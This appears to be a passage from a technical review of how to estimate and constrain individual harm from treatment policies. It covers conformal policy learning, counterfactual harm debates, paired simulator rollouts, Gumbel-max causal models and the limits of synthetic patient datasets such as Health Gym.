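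Random assignment guarantees the limit if the new person comes from the same population, because their place in the ranking is then as likely to be high or low as that of anyone in the remaining data. The limit holds for samples of any size, even when the model predicts poorly, although a poor model may cause the policy to miss people who would benefit. With observational data, the limit holds only approximately in large samples, and it requires a good model of either the outcomes or the treatment decisions. The theory covers a single decision with a good-or-bad outcome, so it does not extend directly to the long treatment sequences of reinforcement learning.

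Jin and Egami tested the method in four simulated settings with 500 to 2,000 people in the training data, a limit of 10% and 200 repetitions. They paired the outcomes in the worst way the success rates allowed. Their policies stayed at or below the limit, while all three alternatives exceeded it by a wide margin. One alternative ignored harm, one needed an accurate estimate of the upper bound, and one assumed that the outcomes were not negatively correlated, which they deliberately made false in the simulations. The comparison confirms that the guarantee holds in the situation it was designed for. With a milder pairing, the assumption about correlation could have been correct, and conformal policy learning would have withheld treatment from more people than necessary.

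Jin and Egami also applied the method to a trial of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, which Costello and colleagues published in 2024. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief. Some then talked with a GPT model instructed to persuade them out of it, and the others had a neutral conversation with the model. Jin and Egami counted a final rating below 50 as a good outcome. A person is harmed here if their rating would have ended below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami set a limit of 2.5% and tested the resulting policies on 667 participants held out of training.

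| Policy | People assigned the persuasive conversation | Estimated upper bound on harm | Estimated share with belief below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, aiming for the best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, aiming to treat the most people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

Without the participants' characteristics, the upper bound on harm from treating everyone would have been 10%, because 10% of people ended below 50 after the neutral conversation. Using those characteristics lowered the bound to 3.9%.

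The conformal policies treated more than 90% of participants, but fewer people benefited than if everyone had been treated. The policy that assigned 605 conversations left about 13 fewer people with a rating below 50. It prevented at most about 10 cases of harm and may have prevented none, since the true harm rate could be zero. The harm estimates for the first three policies also have standard errors of about one percentage point, so a test on 667 people cannot confirm that harm stayed below 2.5%. The theorem supports that limit more strongly than the test does.

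### Should harm that nobody can observe guide decisions?

Beckers and colleagues recount a medical dispute over whether to accept a lower average outcome to prevent possible harm. The dispute centres on an invented example from Mueller and Pearl, in which a trial of a drug for a deadly disease gives the same results for men and women. A survey then records what happens when patients choose for themselves.

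| | Survive with drug (trial) | Survive without drug (trial) | Choose the drug (survey) | Survive among choosers | Survive among avoiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 21% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Women | 49% | 21% | 70% | 27% | 70% |

The trial alone shows only that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of each sex and kills between 0 and 21%. The survey narrows both ranges to single values. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, compared with 21% when none of them takes the drug. The drug must account for the difference, so it saves at least 49% of men. It cannot save more than that, because only 49% survive when all of them take it. Since the drug raises survival by 28 points on average, it must also kill 21%.

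Any woman whom the drug would save either chose it and survived or avoided it and died. Those two groups make up 19% and 9% of women, so the drug saves at most 28%. The average effect, which is the share saved minus the share killed, is also 28%, so the drug kills no women. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take the drug without hesitation, whereas men face a real decision.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that, given the same information about patients, any rule other than choosing the treatment with the better average result leads to fewer recoveries. If doctors withheld the drug from 100 men, 21 would survive instead of 49. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment they never receive, since that seems to require a fully deterministic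 world. They add that even if such outcomes exist, the conditions needed to combine a trial with a survey will almost never hold in practice. For example, Mueller and Pearl assume that a person responds to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it.

The data on men support a treatment rule that does not depend on unobservable outcomes. If the two sets of data fit together as Mueller and Pearl assume, every man who chose the drug would have died without it, and every man who avoided it would have died on it. A man's own preference therefore separates those whom the drug can save from those whom it can kill. If doctors followed that preference, 70% of men would survive, compared with 49% if every man took the drug. A doctor could justify this by comparing average survival with and without the drug among men with the same preference. Sarvet and Stensrud develop this use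 of combined data, without relying on counterfactual harm, in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). In their reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two ways of determining harm always agree, so people on both sides would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The disagreement remains when nobody has a marker like the men's preferences. A patient who cares only about survival has no reason to distinguish a drug that saves 49% and kills 21% from one that saves 28% and kills nobody, because the chance of surviving is 49% with either. The difference matters to someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give that view a mathematical form. A useful treatment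 earns u_g, a harmful one loses u_l, and every treatment costs c. Treatment is worthwhile when

u_g × (share helped) − u_l × (share harmed) > c

When u_l equals u_g, only the average effect and the cost matter, which is Dawid and Senn's rule if treatment costs nothing. For the men, again with no cost, the drug is worthwhile unless a death it causes counts more than 2.33 (49/21) times as much as a death it prevents. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends such preferences as coherent by deriving them from axioms, and argues that statisticians should not prescribe a decision-maker's preferences. Because they are coherent, the approach is not open to the charge of being confused, but a decision-maker who withholds the drug on this basis still has to accept 28 extra deaths per 100 untreated men.

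Penalising harm also requires estimating it, and a trial may not provide enough information. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers a case in which a caused death counts three times as much as a prevented one. For a good-or-bad outcome, this is the same as a penalty weight of β = 2. The average gain of 0.28 then justifies treatment only if the harm rate is below 0.14. The trial data are consistent with any rate from 0 to 0.21, so they cannot settle the decision. However, a decision does not always require knowing the exact harm rate. In an example that Dawid and Senn had used to show that harm can remain unknown even after adding a survey, the bounds were narrow enough to justify treatment at the same weight.

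When the best decision is unclear, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some alternative. The choice of alternative can change the decision. Suppose β = 2 and only the trial data for the men are available. Compared with never treating, giving the drug could turn out 0.14 worse, so the cautious choice is to withhold it. Compared with always treating, withholding the drug could turn out 0.28 worse, so the cautious choice is to give it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also consider an ideal policy chosen using the true harm rate. Compared with that policy, giving the drug could turn out 0.14 worse and withholding it 0.28 worse, so the men receive the drug.

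The same sensitivity appears in clinical data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive procedure for examining the heart. The rules for who should undergo it varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the alternative chosen for comparison. Policies that lowered the upper bound on the share of patients harmed also raised the upper bound on the share whom doctors failed to save.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, look for agreement at the level of a whole population. They consider it an open ethical question whether to withhold the drug from men, but they think women should clearly receive it first if there is too little for everyone. They seek the policy with the best average outcome among those that keep harm within a limit under the worst pairing. In many cases, this means treating groups in order, starting with those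 that gain most per unit of possible harm. They point out that the exact figures of 21% and zero in Mueller and Pearl's example are a peculiarity of its survey data, and that real data rarely determine harm so precisely.

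## Simulators in which the alternative outcome can be computed

A patient's record shows the result of one action. A simulator can take the same patient, or the same vehicle, through both actions, so an evaluator can count the cases that end worse instead of estimating how many there might be. The procedure is a paired rollout, where a rollout is one simulated run of a policy:

1. Save the complete state of the simulator, including traits of the patient or vehicle that the policy cannot observe.
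2. Run the learned policy for a set number of steps, and record the outcomes and every random disturbance, such as a patch of ice or a chance drop in blood pressure.
3. Restore the saved state.
4. Run the reference policy from there, applying the recorded disturbances at the same steps.
5. Compare the two results to find whether the learned policy did worse, and by how much.

Repeating this from thousands of starting states gives a harm rate and a harm value.

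The result depends heavily on step 4. In the earlier example, outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the average gain is 0.5 points. If both runs share the same disturbances, ρ = 1 and nobody loses. If the program draws new disturbances for the second run, ρ = 0 and 36% of cases appear to suffer harm, only because the reference run had better luck. The average gain is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at returns will not notice which method the program used.

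Programmers often try to give both runs the same disturbances by starting them from the same random seed. This fails if one policy makes the simulator draw more random numbers than the other, because every later disturbance then falls at the wrong step. The earlier check, which compares the reference policy with itself, will catch redrawn disturbances but not this misalignment, because two identical runs draw the same number of random numbers.

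Sharing disturbances also assumes that the policy's actions do not affect them. That is reasonable for ice on a road, but less so for another driver, who may react to the vehicle. Vaskov and colleagues mention a compromise that Lucas and Kemp proposed in 2015, in which a stability parameter sets the chance that the second run keeps a disturbance instead of redrawing it.

### Two synthetic treatment problems

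Li and colleagues test their method on two invented treatment problems. In both, one number X describes a person's state, and the action A is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The linear version is

next state = 0.8X − 0.2 + 0.3A + ω

outcome = 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.6AX + ν

where ω and ν are normal disturbances with mean zero, written N(0, 0.1) and N(0, 0.05). The behaviour policy treats a person with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5X)).

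Both potential outcomes contain the same ν, so subtracting the untreated outcome from the treated one leaves −0.6X. Treatment therefore makes a person worse off at that step exactly when X is above zero, by 0.6X. The behaviour policy treats people more often as X rises, so it is more likely to treat people when treatment immediately harms them.

Treatment also raises the next state, which benefits a person who then goes untreated. For someone at X = 0.3, treatment lowers the current outcome by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points. It raises the next state by 0.3, which adds 0.12 points to the next outcome if treatment then stops, and the benefit shrinks by a fifth at each later step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted later gains total about 0.39 points over a long period, so treating once and then stopping gives a return about 0.21 higher than never treating. A single treatment gives a higher return than none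 for anyone whose state is below about 0.64. Treating some people at an immediate loss can therefore increase return, but a harm penalty discourages it.

In the linear equations, whether constant treatment looks harmful also depends on where the paired runs start. Without random disturbances, a person who receives treatment at every step settles at X = 0.5, with an outcome of 0.2. A person who never receives it settles at X = −1, with an outcome of −0.1. If the evaluator restarts the comparison at each step, constant treatment appears to lower the outcome by 0.3 points each time, because an untreated person at X = 0.5 would score 0.5. If the evaluator runs both policies from the beginning, constant treatment eventually raises the outcome by 0.3 points per step. Li and colleagues penalise the loss measured by the first comparison.

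The nonlinear version is

next state = tanh(0.7X + 0.5A − 0.25) + 0.25 sin(1.3X + 0.5A) + ω

outcome = 0.3 + 0.25 sin(X + 0.4A) + 0.15(X + 0.3A)² + 0.2A cos(1.5X) − 0.3A + ν

with N(0, 0.1) for both disturbances. Within the range that people's states normally reach, treatment improves the immediate outcome only when X lies between about −0.11 and 0.37, and then by no more than 0.015 points. Nearly all of its value comes from later states. Without disturbances, constant treatment leads to an outcome of about 0.51 and no treatment to about 0.24.

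These problems are a good test of whether a method can weigh an immediate loss against a later gain, but they do not test the difficulty in the four-patient example, where people in the same state respond differently. In these simulations, everyone in a given state gains or loses the same amount from treatment, so the harm rate in each state is either 0 or 1, and harm at a step is the same as a negative average effect. A policy that observes X has all the information it needs to avoid step-by-step harm completely. Li and colleagues also set ρ to its true value of 1, so the experiments do not test how the method performs when the assumed correlation is wrong. Their finding that the penalty reduced harm but also lowered the return still describes the trade-off over time.

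An evaluator could add the missing difficulty by including a term bA in the linear outcome, where b is a personal response to treatment, unknown to the policy and drawn for each decision from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. At X = −0.5, treatment would still help by 0.3 points on average, but it would harm the 16% of people whose b is below −0.3. If the 0.05 in N(0, 0.05) is a variance, the true correlation between a person's two outcomes would be about 0.6, and a program that still used ρ = 1 would estimate a harm rate of 2%. The paired rollout would still give the correct 16%, as long as both runs used the same b.

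### A rover and a tractor-trailer

In the simulators of Vaskov and colleagues, runs differ in ways the policy cannot fully observe. In the first task, a rover drives through a U-shaped corridor and must stop within half a metre of a goal. The surface friction varies between runs, from 0.3 to 1.0, and the rover receives only a noisy reading of it. In the second task, a tractor must reverse a trailer into a parking space, and the policy has no information about the trailer's wheelbase, which also varies. In a paired run, the braking policy faces the same friction or wheelbase, and the same random disturbances, as the learned policy.

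In the reference, both vehicles brake as hard as possible. The rover also steers towards the middle of the corridor, while the tractor-trailer does not steer. A violation means crossing the corridor's boundary or hitting an obstacle. The size of a violation is measured as a distance for the rover. For the tractor-trailer, Vaskov and colleagues multiply that distance by 1 + v²/2, where v is the speed, so that faster collisions count more.

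Harm is the amount by which the learned policy's worst violation exceeds the worst violation under braking. If the learned policy causes a violation of 0.5 and braking would have caused one of 0.2, the harm is 0.3. If both avoid a violation, there is no harm, even if braking would have left more room. During training, the program makes this comparison from every state the vehicle visits. It simulates braking for only five steps (2.5 seconds) for the rover and four for the tractor-trailer, then uses a learned estimate of what would follow. The extra simulation and learning added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the tractor-trailer.

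Vaskov and colleagues tested each policy on 20,000 simulated vehicles with random starting conditions. Braking could not prevent a violation from 22% of the tractor-trailer's starts, compared with half of the rover's. They report four measures:

- Recall is the share of vehicles that avoid a violation, among those for which braking would have avoided one.
- The discovery rate reflects how often the learned policy avoids a violation that braking would not have avoided.
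- Success is the share of vehicles that reach the goal safely, again among those that braking would have kept safe.
- Harm probability is the chance that a vehicle incurs any harm relative to braking.

They compared ten training constraints. Four, including the published methods Direct Behavior Specification and Instantaneous Constrained RL, limit violations without using braking as a reference and train only from easier starts, with the vehicle stationary. Two require the policy to do no worse than braking on average across all starts, and another two compare averages at each state the vehicle visits. The last two limit harm by comparing runs with the same disturbances. Apart from the two published methods, the constraints come in pairs, with one limiting the size of the violation or harm and the other limiting its probability.

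| Constraint | Rover: recall | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: recall | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Behavior Specification | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Instantaneous Constrained RL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Violations (size) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Violations (probability) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
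| Average over all starts (size) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Average over all starts (probability) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| Average at each state (size) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Average at each state (probability) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Harm (size) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Harm (probability) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

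A harm constraint gives the lowest harm probability in both tasks, but the more effective type of constraint differs between them. On the rover, limiting the probability of harm gives a harm probability of 0.02, while limiting the size of harm gives 0.05, which is no better than several alternatives. On the tractor-trailer, limiting the size gives 0.11 and limiting the probability gives 0.17.

Vaskov and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each task measures violations. When a collision is unavoidable, the tractor does no harm only if it brakes as hard as the reference policy, because softer braking makes the impact slightly faster. The learned policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, so it rarely brakes at the exact maximum. A constraint on probability counts slightly soft braking and a full-speed collision as equally bad, so it does little to train the policy to brake harder,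 whereas a constraint on size rewards each reduction in impact speed. In the rover task, the measure does not include speed, and the policy can often reach zero harm by steering towards the middle of the corridor.

The recall figures are consistent with this explanation. With the size constraint, about 6% of the tractor-trailers that braking would have kept safe still have a violation. The vehicles with these violations make up roughly 5% of all starts, so if the harm probability of 0.11 covers all starts, more than half of the harm must arise in other ways. Some vehicles would also have collided under braking, but collide harder under the learned policy. Others may do worse than they would have by braking from a later point in the run. With the probability constraint, these other cases account for about 11 of the 17 percentage points of harm probability.

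The results for the alternatives also show why averages are weak protection. A policy that only has to match braking on average across all starts can cause worse collisions from some starts if it prevents enough collisions from others. On the tractor-trailer, the size version of that constraint had the lowest recall and the highest harm of all ten. Comparing averages at each state stops a policy from offsetting harm at one start against benefit at another, but still allows a manoeuvre that works well on a dry surface and badly on ice, provided the average is acceptable. Limiting the size of harm lowered the harm probability on the tractor-trailer from 0.14 to 0.11 compared with that constraint. Measuring safety alone can also be misleading. On the rover, one policy had a recall of 0.98 but a success rate of only 0.89, so many of its vehicles avoided a violation without reaching the goal.

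The discovery rates were between 0.01 and 0.03 on the rover and between 0.06 and 0.09 on the tractor-trailer. The tractor-trailer's rates were higher partly because its reference, a braking policy that never swerves, is weaker.

With 20,000 test vehicles, chance variation in the starts is too small to explain a difference between 0.11 and 0.14. Variation between training runs could be larger, but it can't be estimated from the published figures, which include only one result per method. The advantage of the harm constraints also depends on which version an evaluator chooses in advance for each task. The size version had no clear benefit on the rover, and the probability version did not clearly reduce harm probability on the tractor-trailer.

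### When a simulator draws outcomes from probabilities

Friction and wheelbase are physical quantities that a program can carry over from one run to the next. Many medical simulators instead contain only the probability of each possible next state, and the program uses random numbers to choose one.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a widely used simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The state contains heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, each with a few levels such as low, normal and high. At every step, a policy can turn antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation on or off, which gives eight possible actions. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal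 at once, and leaves hospital when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is −1 for death, +1 for discharge and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

When a program samples outcomes from probabilities, the harm rate depends on how the program turns random numbers into outcomes. Suppose that under standard care 10% of patients die, 40% show no change and 50% are discharged, while under a new treatment 10% die, 30% show no change and 60% are discharged. A program can pair each patient's outcomes under the two treatments in several ways that all reproduce these percentages.

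| How the program pairs the outcomes | Share of patients worse off with the new treatment |
|---|---|
| One shared random number, outcomes listed as death, no change, discharge | 0% |
| One shared set of Gumbel random numbers | 0.9% |
| One shared random number, outcomes listed as no change, death, discharge | 10% |
| New random numbers for the second run | 24% |
| The pairing that does the most harm | 40% |

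In the first and third rows, the program divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome and checks where a random number falls. Listing "no change" before "death" shifts the intervals, so a number between 0.3 and 0.4 gives no change under standard care and death under the new treatment. A programmer could choose this order without thinking about harm. Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes, in which swapping two items in the list changes what would have happened to the same patient.

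Their own solution, the Gumbel-max model, avoids any dependence on order. For each possible outcome j, the program draws a number g_j from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log(probability of j) + g_j

The alternative action changes the probabilities but not the g_j. For a recorded patient, the g_j are unknown, so the program draws sets of g_j that would have produced the recorded outcome and uses them to compute the outcome under the alternative action.

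Oberst and Sontag justify this choice with a property they call counterfactual stability. A patient's outcome can change from i to j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. For example, if an action raises the probability of discharge by a larger factor than that of any other outcome, a patient who was discharged without it would also have been discharged with it. They acknowledge that no data can show whether the model is right.

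When an outcome is either good or bad, counterfactual stability implies the lowest harm rate consistent with the data. In the earlier trial with success rates of 55% and 65%, it implies a harm rate of zero, although the data are consistent with any rate up to 35%. Gumbel-max estimates are therefore optimistic for such outcomes, and a low harm rate may result only from assuming counterfactual stability.

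*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Gumbel-max model does not always keep a patient's outcome unchanged as often as the probabilities permit, and that no single rule can do so for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. In the invented example, the model changes 10.9% of outcomes when 10% would be enough, and this excess produces its 0.9% harm rate. Lorberbom and colleagues instead train a pairing rule to meet a stated goal, such as the least random variation in the estimated difference between two treatments. Such a rule is useful for estimating an average effect with fewer simulations, but it is a poor basis for measuring harm because choosing a rule to reduce variation also changes how many people appear to be harmed.

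### Errors in a learned simulator

Oberst and Sontag used their simulator to show how paired outcomes can reveal a bad policy. They generated records for 1,000 patients under a near-optimal policy, then removed glucose and diabetes from the records. They used the remaining data to estimate the probability of each transition and train a new policy. For every recorded patient, they simulated five alternative courses under the new policy, then grouped patients by recorded result and most common alternative result. Patients who left hospital alive but would have died under the new policy are cases of individual harm relative to recorded care.

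According to the learned model, about 10% of patients had died but would probably have been discharged under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these patients and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it did not include glucose, and most patients in the records whose other three vital signs were normal did go home once treatment stopped.

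The original simulator provides a check on the learned model. Across 100 repetitions, the average reward under recorded care was 0.31. The learned model predicted 0.81 for the new policy, which actually achieved −0.27. Restoring the glucose and diabetes variables lowered the prediction to 0.58 and raised the actual reward only to −0.19, so missing variables explain only part of the error. The complete records have 1,440 possible states, and 1,000 patients provide little information about many of them.

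A paired rollout in a learned model can give a precise but wrong harm figure if the model has the wrong probabilities or pairs the outcomes wrongly.

### Dropping the Gumbel-max assumption

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, measure how much depends on the pairing when the probabilities are known. Suppose an observed transition had probability p, and a different transition, from another state or under another action, has probability q. Given the observation, and without any assumption about the pairing, the chance that the second transition would have occurred lies between

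max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p)

In one of their examples, p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, so the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this implausible because the state could have followed the original action and did not, and they see no reason for that observation to raise the chance above 0.6. They add this as a second assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity. Together with counterfactual stability, it narrows the range in this example to the single value 0.6.

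In larger problems, the two assumptions have less effect. Lally and colleagues applied their method to a version of the sepsis simulator, where the range for transitions that remained possible had an average width of 0.138 with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither. In a small navigation task where the agent often moves in an unintended direction, the average width was 0.552 with both and 0.646 with neither, so most of the uncertainty in that task remains even if an evaluator accepts both assumptions.

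Lally and colleagues then looked for the policy that would have done best in hindsight for each of 100 recorded sepsis patients. They searched once using the Gumbel-max model and once using a cautious method that maximised the reward under the worst pairing in the range. Rewards ranged from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge, with intermediate values based on the number of abnormal vital signs. Under the worst pairing, the Gumbel-max policies had an average total reward of −85, compared with 1,660 for the cautious policies. This comparison favours the cautious policies, which were designed for the worst pairing, but it still shows that a treatment plan can look good under the Gumbel-max model and do badly under another model that fits the same probabilities. A cautious policy can also do worse on average across the possible pairings, as it did for one patient with a catastrophic recorded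 course.

In another test, they used recorded runs of one policy in the navigation task to estimate the average return of a better one. Both their range and the Gumbel-max estimate agreed well with the true value. This is expected, because the pairing does not affect a policy's average result.

Lally and colleagues report rewards but do not calculate how many patients a policy would harm. Their ranges could give the highest and lowest chance of harm for each patient, which would be more informative than a single Gumbel-max figure.

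### A diabetes simulator

The UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator could provide a more realistic test. It models how glucose responds to food and insulin in a set of virtual patients, each with different physiological parameters. Two patients with the same glucose reading can respond differently to the same insulin dose, which cannot happen in the equations of Li and colleagues.

An evaluator could run a virtual patient under a new dosing policy and under standard dosing, with the same meals and sensor errors, then compare the time spent with dangerously low glucose. Because the simulator calculates glucose from physiological equations, the evaluator would not need a Gumbel-max assumption to pair the two runs. Researchers have often used the simulator to test insulin policies, but no published study appears to measure individual harm in it. The harm rate from such a study would apply to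 real patients only if the virtual patients differ from one another about as much as real ones do.

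## Patient records, synthetic patients and benchmarks built from them

In their HIV experiment, Li and colleagues use data on 8,916 synthetic patients, generated by a computer program trained on real people's records. They describe the data as a "real-world HIV dataset". Researchers use similar phrases for original patient records, simulators fitted to records and randomised trials, although these support different conclusions.

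| | Return of a new policy | Individual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | An estimate, which requires the state to include whatever guided the doctors' choices | A range, or a single figure if the evaluator assumes how outcomes pair up |
| Synthetic patients | The same kind of estimate, if the program reproduced the effects of treatment | The same kind of range, plus the program's errors |
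| Simulator fitted to records | An exact value for the simulator, not for patients | An exact count for the simulator, given the programmer's pairing of outcomes |
| Randomised trial | A direct comparison of the policies or treatments in the trial | A range |

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, used original records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients in Boston, to train policies that balance survival against length of stay. No patients were treated using these policies, so Bansal and Sharma estimated the results with two standard methods. When only survival counted, a policy trained to imitate the clinicians scored 0.045 by one method and 0.529 by the other, so even estimates of a policy's return can be very uncertain.

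MedGym, described in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a simulator fitted to patient records. It contains 770 models, each specific to one sepsis patient in the MIMIC-III database. The simulated patients can respond differently to the same drug, which is useful for measuring harm. But the simulator has to infer a patient's response to any treatment they did not receive from the form of the model or from other patients' records.

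A randomised trial can test a whole policy, not just a single treatment, by assigning some patients to the policy and others to usual care. Like a trial of one drug, it still gives only a range for individual harm.

### Health Gym

*The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022) provides three sets of synthetic patients for researchers who cannot easily obtain confidential records. Two are based on MIMIC-III and the third on EuResist, a database of people with HIV.

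| Set | Synthetic patients | Length of each record | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hypotension (low blood pressure) | 3,910 | 48 hours, in 1-hour steps | Fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure |
| Sepsis | 2,164 | 80 hours, in 4-hour steps | Fluids and vasopressors |
| HIV | 8,916 | 60 months, in 1-month steps | Combinations of antiretroviral drugs |

Each synthetic dataset has as many patients as the real cohort it was built from. The real HIV cohort includes only people who started therapy after 2015 and took one of the 50 most common drug combinations, so the synthetic HIV data cannot provide evidence about other combinations.

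Kuo and colleagues produced the patients with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a complete patient record, and the discriminator scores how real a record looks. Training pushes the discriminator to score real records above synthetic ones and the generator to produce records that score higher. Kuo and colleagues also penalised the generator for getting correlations wrong:

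generator loss = −(average realism score) + λ × Σ |r_synthetic − r_real|

The sum covers every pair of variables, r is the correlation between the two variables in a pair, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Health Gym's generator produces treatments and test results together, as columns of the same record, so an evaluator cannot give it a patient and generate the next month under a different drug. Health Gym is therefore a source of logged data, not a simulator, and does not allow paired rollouts.

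To check realism, Kuo and colleagues compared the real and synthetic distributions of each variable with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Seventeen of 20 variables passed in the hypotension set, 43 of 44 in the sepsis set and 12 of 13 in the HIV set. The maximum vasopressor dose failed in the sepsis set and viral load failed in the HIV set, and both also failed a test of variance. These variables matter more than most because vasopressors are one of the two treatments that a sepsis policy controls, and viral load is a main measure of whether HIV treatment is working. Both passed a looser check that their values fell within a plausible range, and Kuo and colleagues concluded that all the variables were realistic. Correlations between variables, and between their trends over time, also closely resembled those in the real data.

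To check privacy, Kuo and colleagues confirmed that no synthetic record exactly copied a real one. They also estimated the chance that somebody could match a synthetic patient to a real person. It was 0.80% in the sepsis set, using age and gender, and 0.041% in the HIV set, using gender and ethnicity. Both are well below the 9% limit that European and Canadian regulators propose for releasing trial data. The hypotension set contains no identifying variables of this kind.

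In a follow-up study, *Generating Synthetic Clinical Data that Capture Class Imbalanced Distributions*, Kuo, Garcia and colleagues (2022) tested whether synthetic data lead to the same treatment decisions as real data. They found that the original type of network suffered from mode collapse on the HIV data, meaning that it kept producing similar patients and missed much of the variety in drug combinations. They built an improved network, then trained treatment policies on the real data and on synthetic data from each network. The policy trained on synthetic data from the improved network suggested similar actions to the policy trained on real data, but the one trained on data from the original type did not. This agreement is better evidence than matching distributions, although a policy trained on real records can also be wrong about drugs that doctors rarely prescribed.

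The real HIV cohort has 332,800 records, while the synthetic set has 534,960 because every synthetic patient has records for a full 60 months. The extra records add no information about real people. If an analyst treats them as new observations, the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

### How realistic data can have the wrong treatment effects

A synthetic dataset can match the distributions and correlations in real records but still misrepresent what treatments do. Suppose doctors give a drug to half of their patients at random, and it raises the outcome by 2 points in younger patients and lowers it by 2 points in older ones. If the two age groups are the same size, the drug and the outcome are uncorrelated. A generator could therefore reproduce every correlation between pairs of variables while giving the drug no effect on anyone, and the synthetic data would omit the harm to older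 patients.

Rare treatments are a problem even when everyone responds the same way. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients receive a drug that raises their average outcome from 5 to 7, but in the synthetic data the drug lowers it to 3. The average across all patients changes only from 5.02 to 4.98. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between the drug and the outcome changes from 0.10 to −0.10, which is easy to miss among dozens of correlations. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 1,000 patients would not normally detect this change in the distribution of outcomes.

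Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, explains why a model that predicts outcomes well can make this kind of error. For a single decision between treatment and no treatment, the part of the prediction loss that comes from the model's errors is

average of (error in expected outcome)² + average of π(1 − π) × (error in treatment effect)²

where π is the share of similar patients who receive the treatment. If half of them receive it, the error in the treatment effect has a weight of 0.25. If 1% receive it, the weight is about 0.01. If nobody does, the weight is zero, and the model can assign any effect to the treatment without making its predictions worse.

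Xu used simulated data with a known treatment effect of 0.42. When a generative adversarial network produced the patients, treatments and outcomes together, the typical error in the estimated effect was about 0.43. Generating only the patients' characteristics and modelling treatments and outcomes separately reduced the typical error to about 0.11. Xu studied single decisions and used a different network from Health Gym's, so the errors may differ in size for Health Gym's data. *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* (2025) also finds the standard quality measures inadequate for data that contain treatments, and proposes alternatives.

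Harm estimates also depend on how much outcomes vary. In the earlier example of an action with an average gain of 0.5 points, the harm rate was 36% when both outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 and were uncorrelated. If mode collapse halved both standard deviations but left the average gain unchanged, the same formula would give 24%.

### Sepsis data from MIMIC

Many reinforcement learning studies of sepsis follow the method that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018 using MIMIC-III. They divided hospital stays into 4-hour blocks and grouped doses of fluids and vasopressors into 25 combinations. Later researchers adapted the same definition of sepsis but selected different patients. Health Gym's sepsis cohort has 2,164 people, while the cohort in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has 19,418.

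The definition of survival can also differ. *Stable CDE Autoencoders* counts deaths within 48 hours of a patient's last observation, which gives a survival rate of 90.8%. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, uses survival to 90 days, which was 77% in its data. A policy with 88% survival would be better than recorded care by the 90-day measure but worse by the 48-hour measure.

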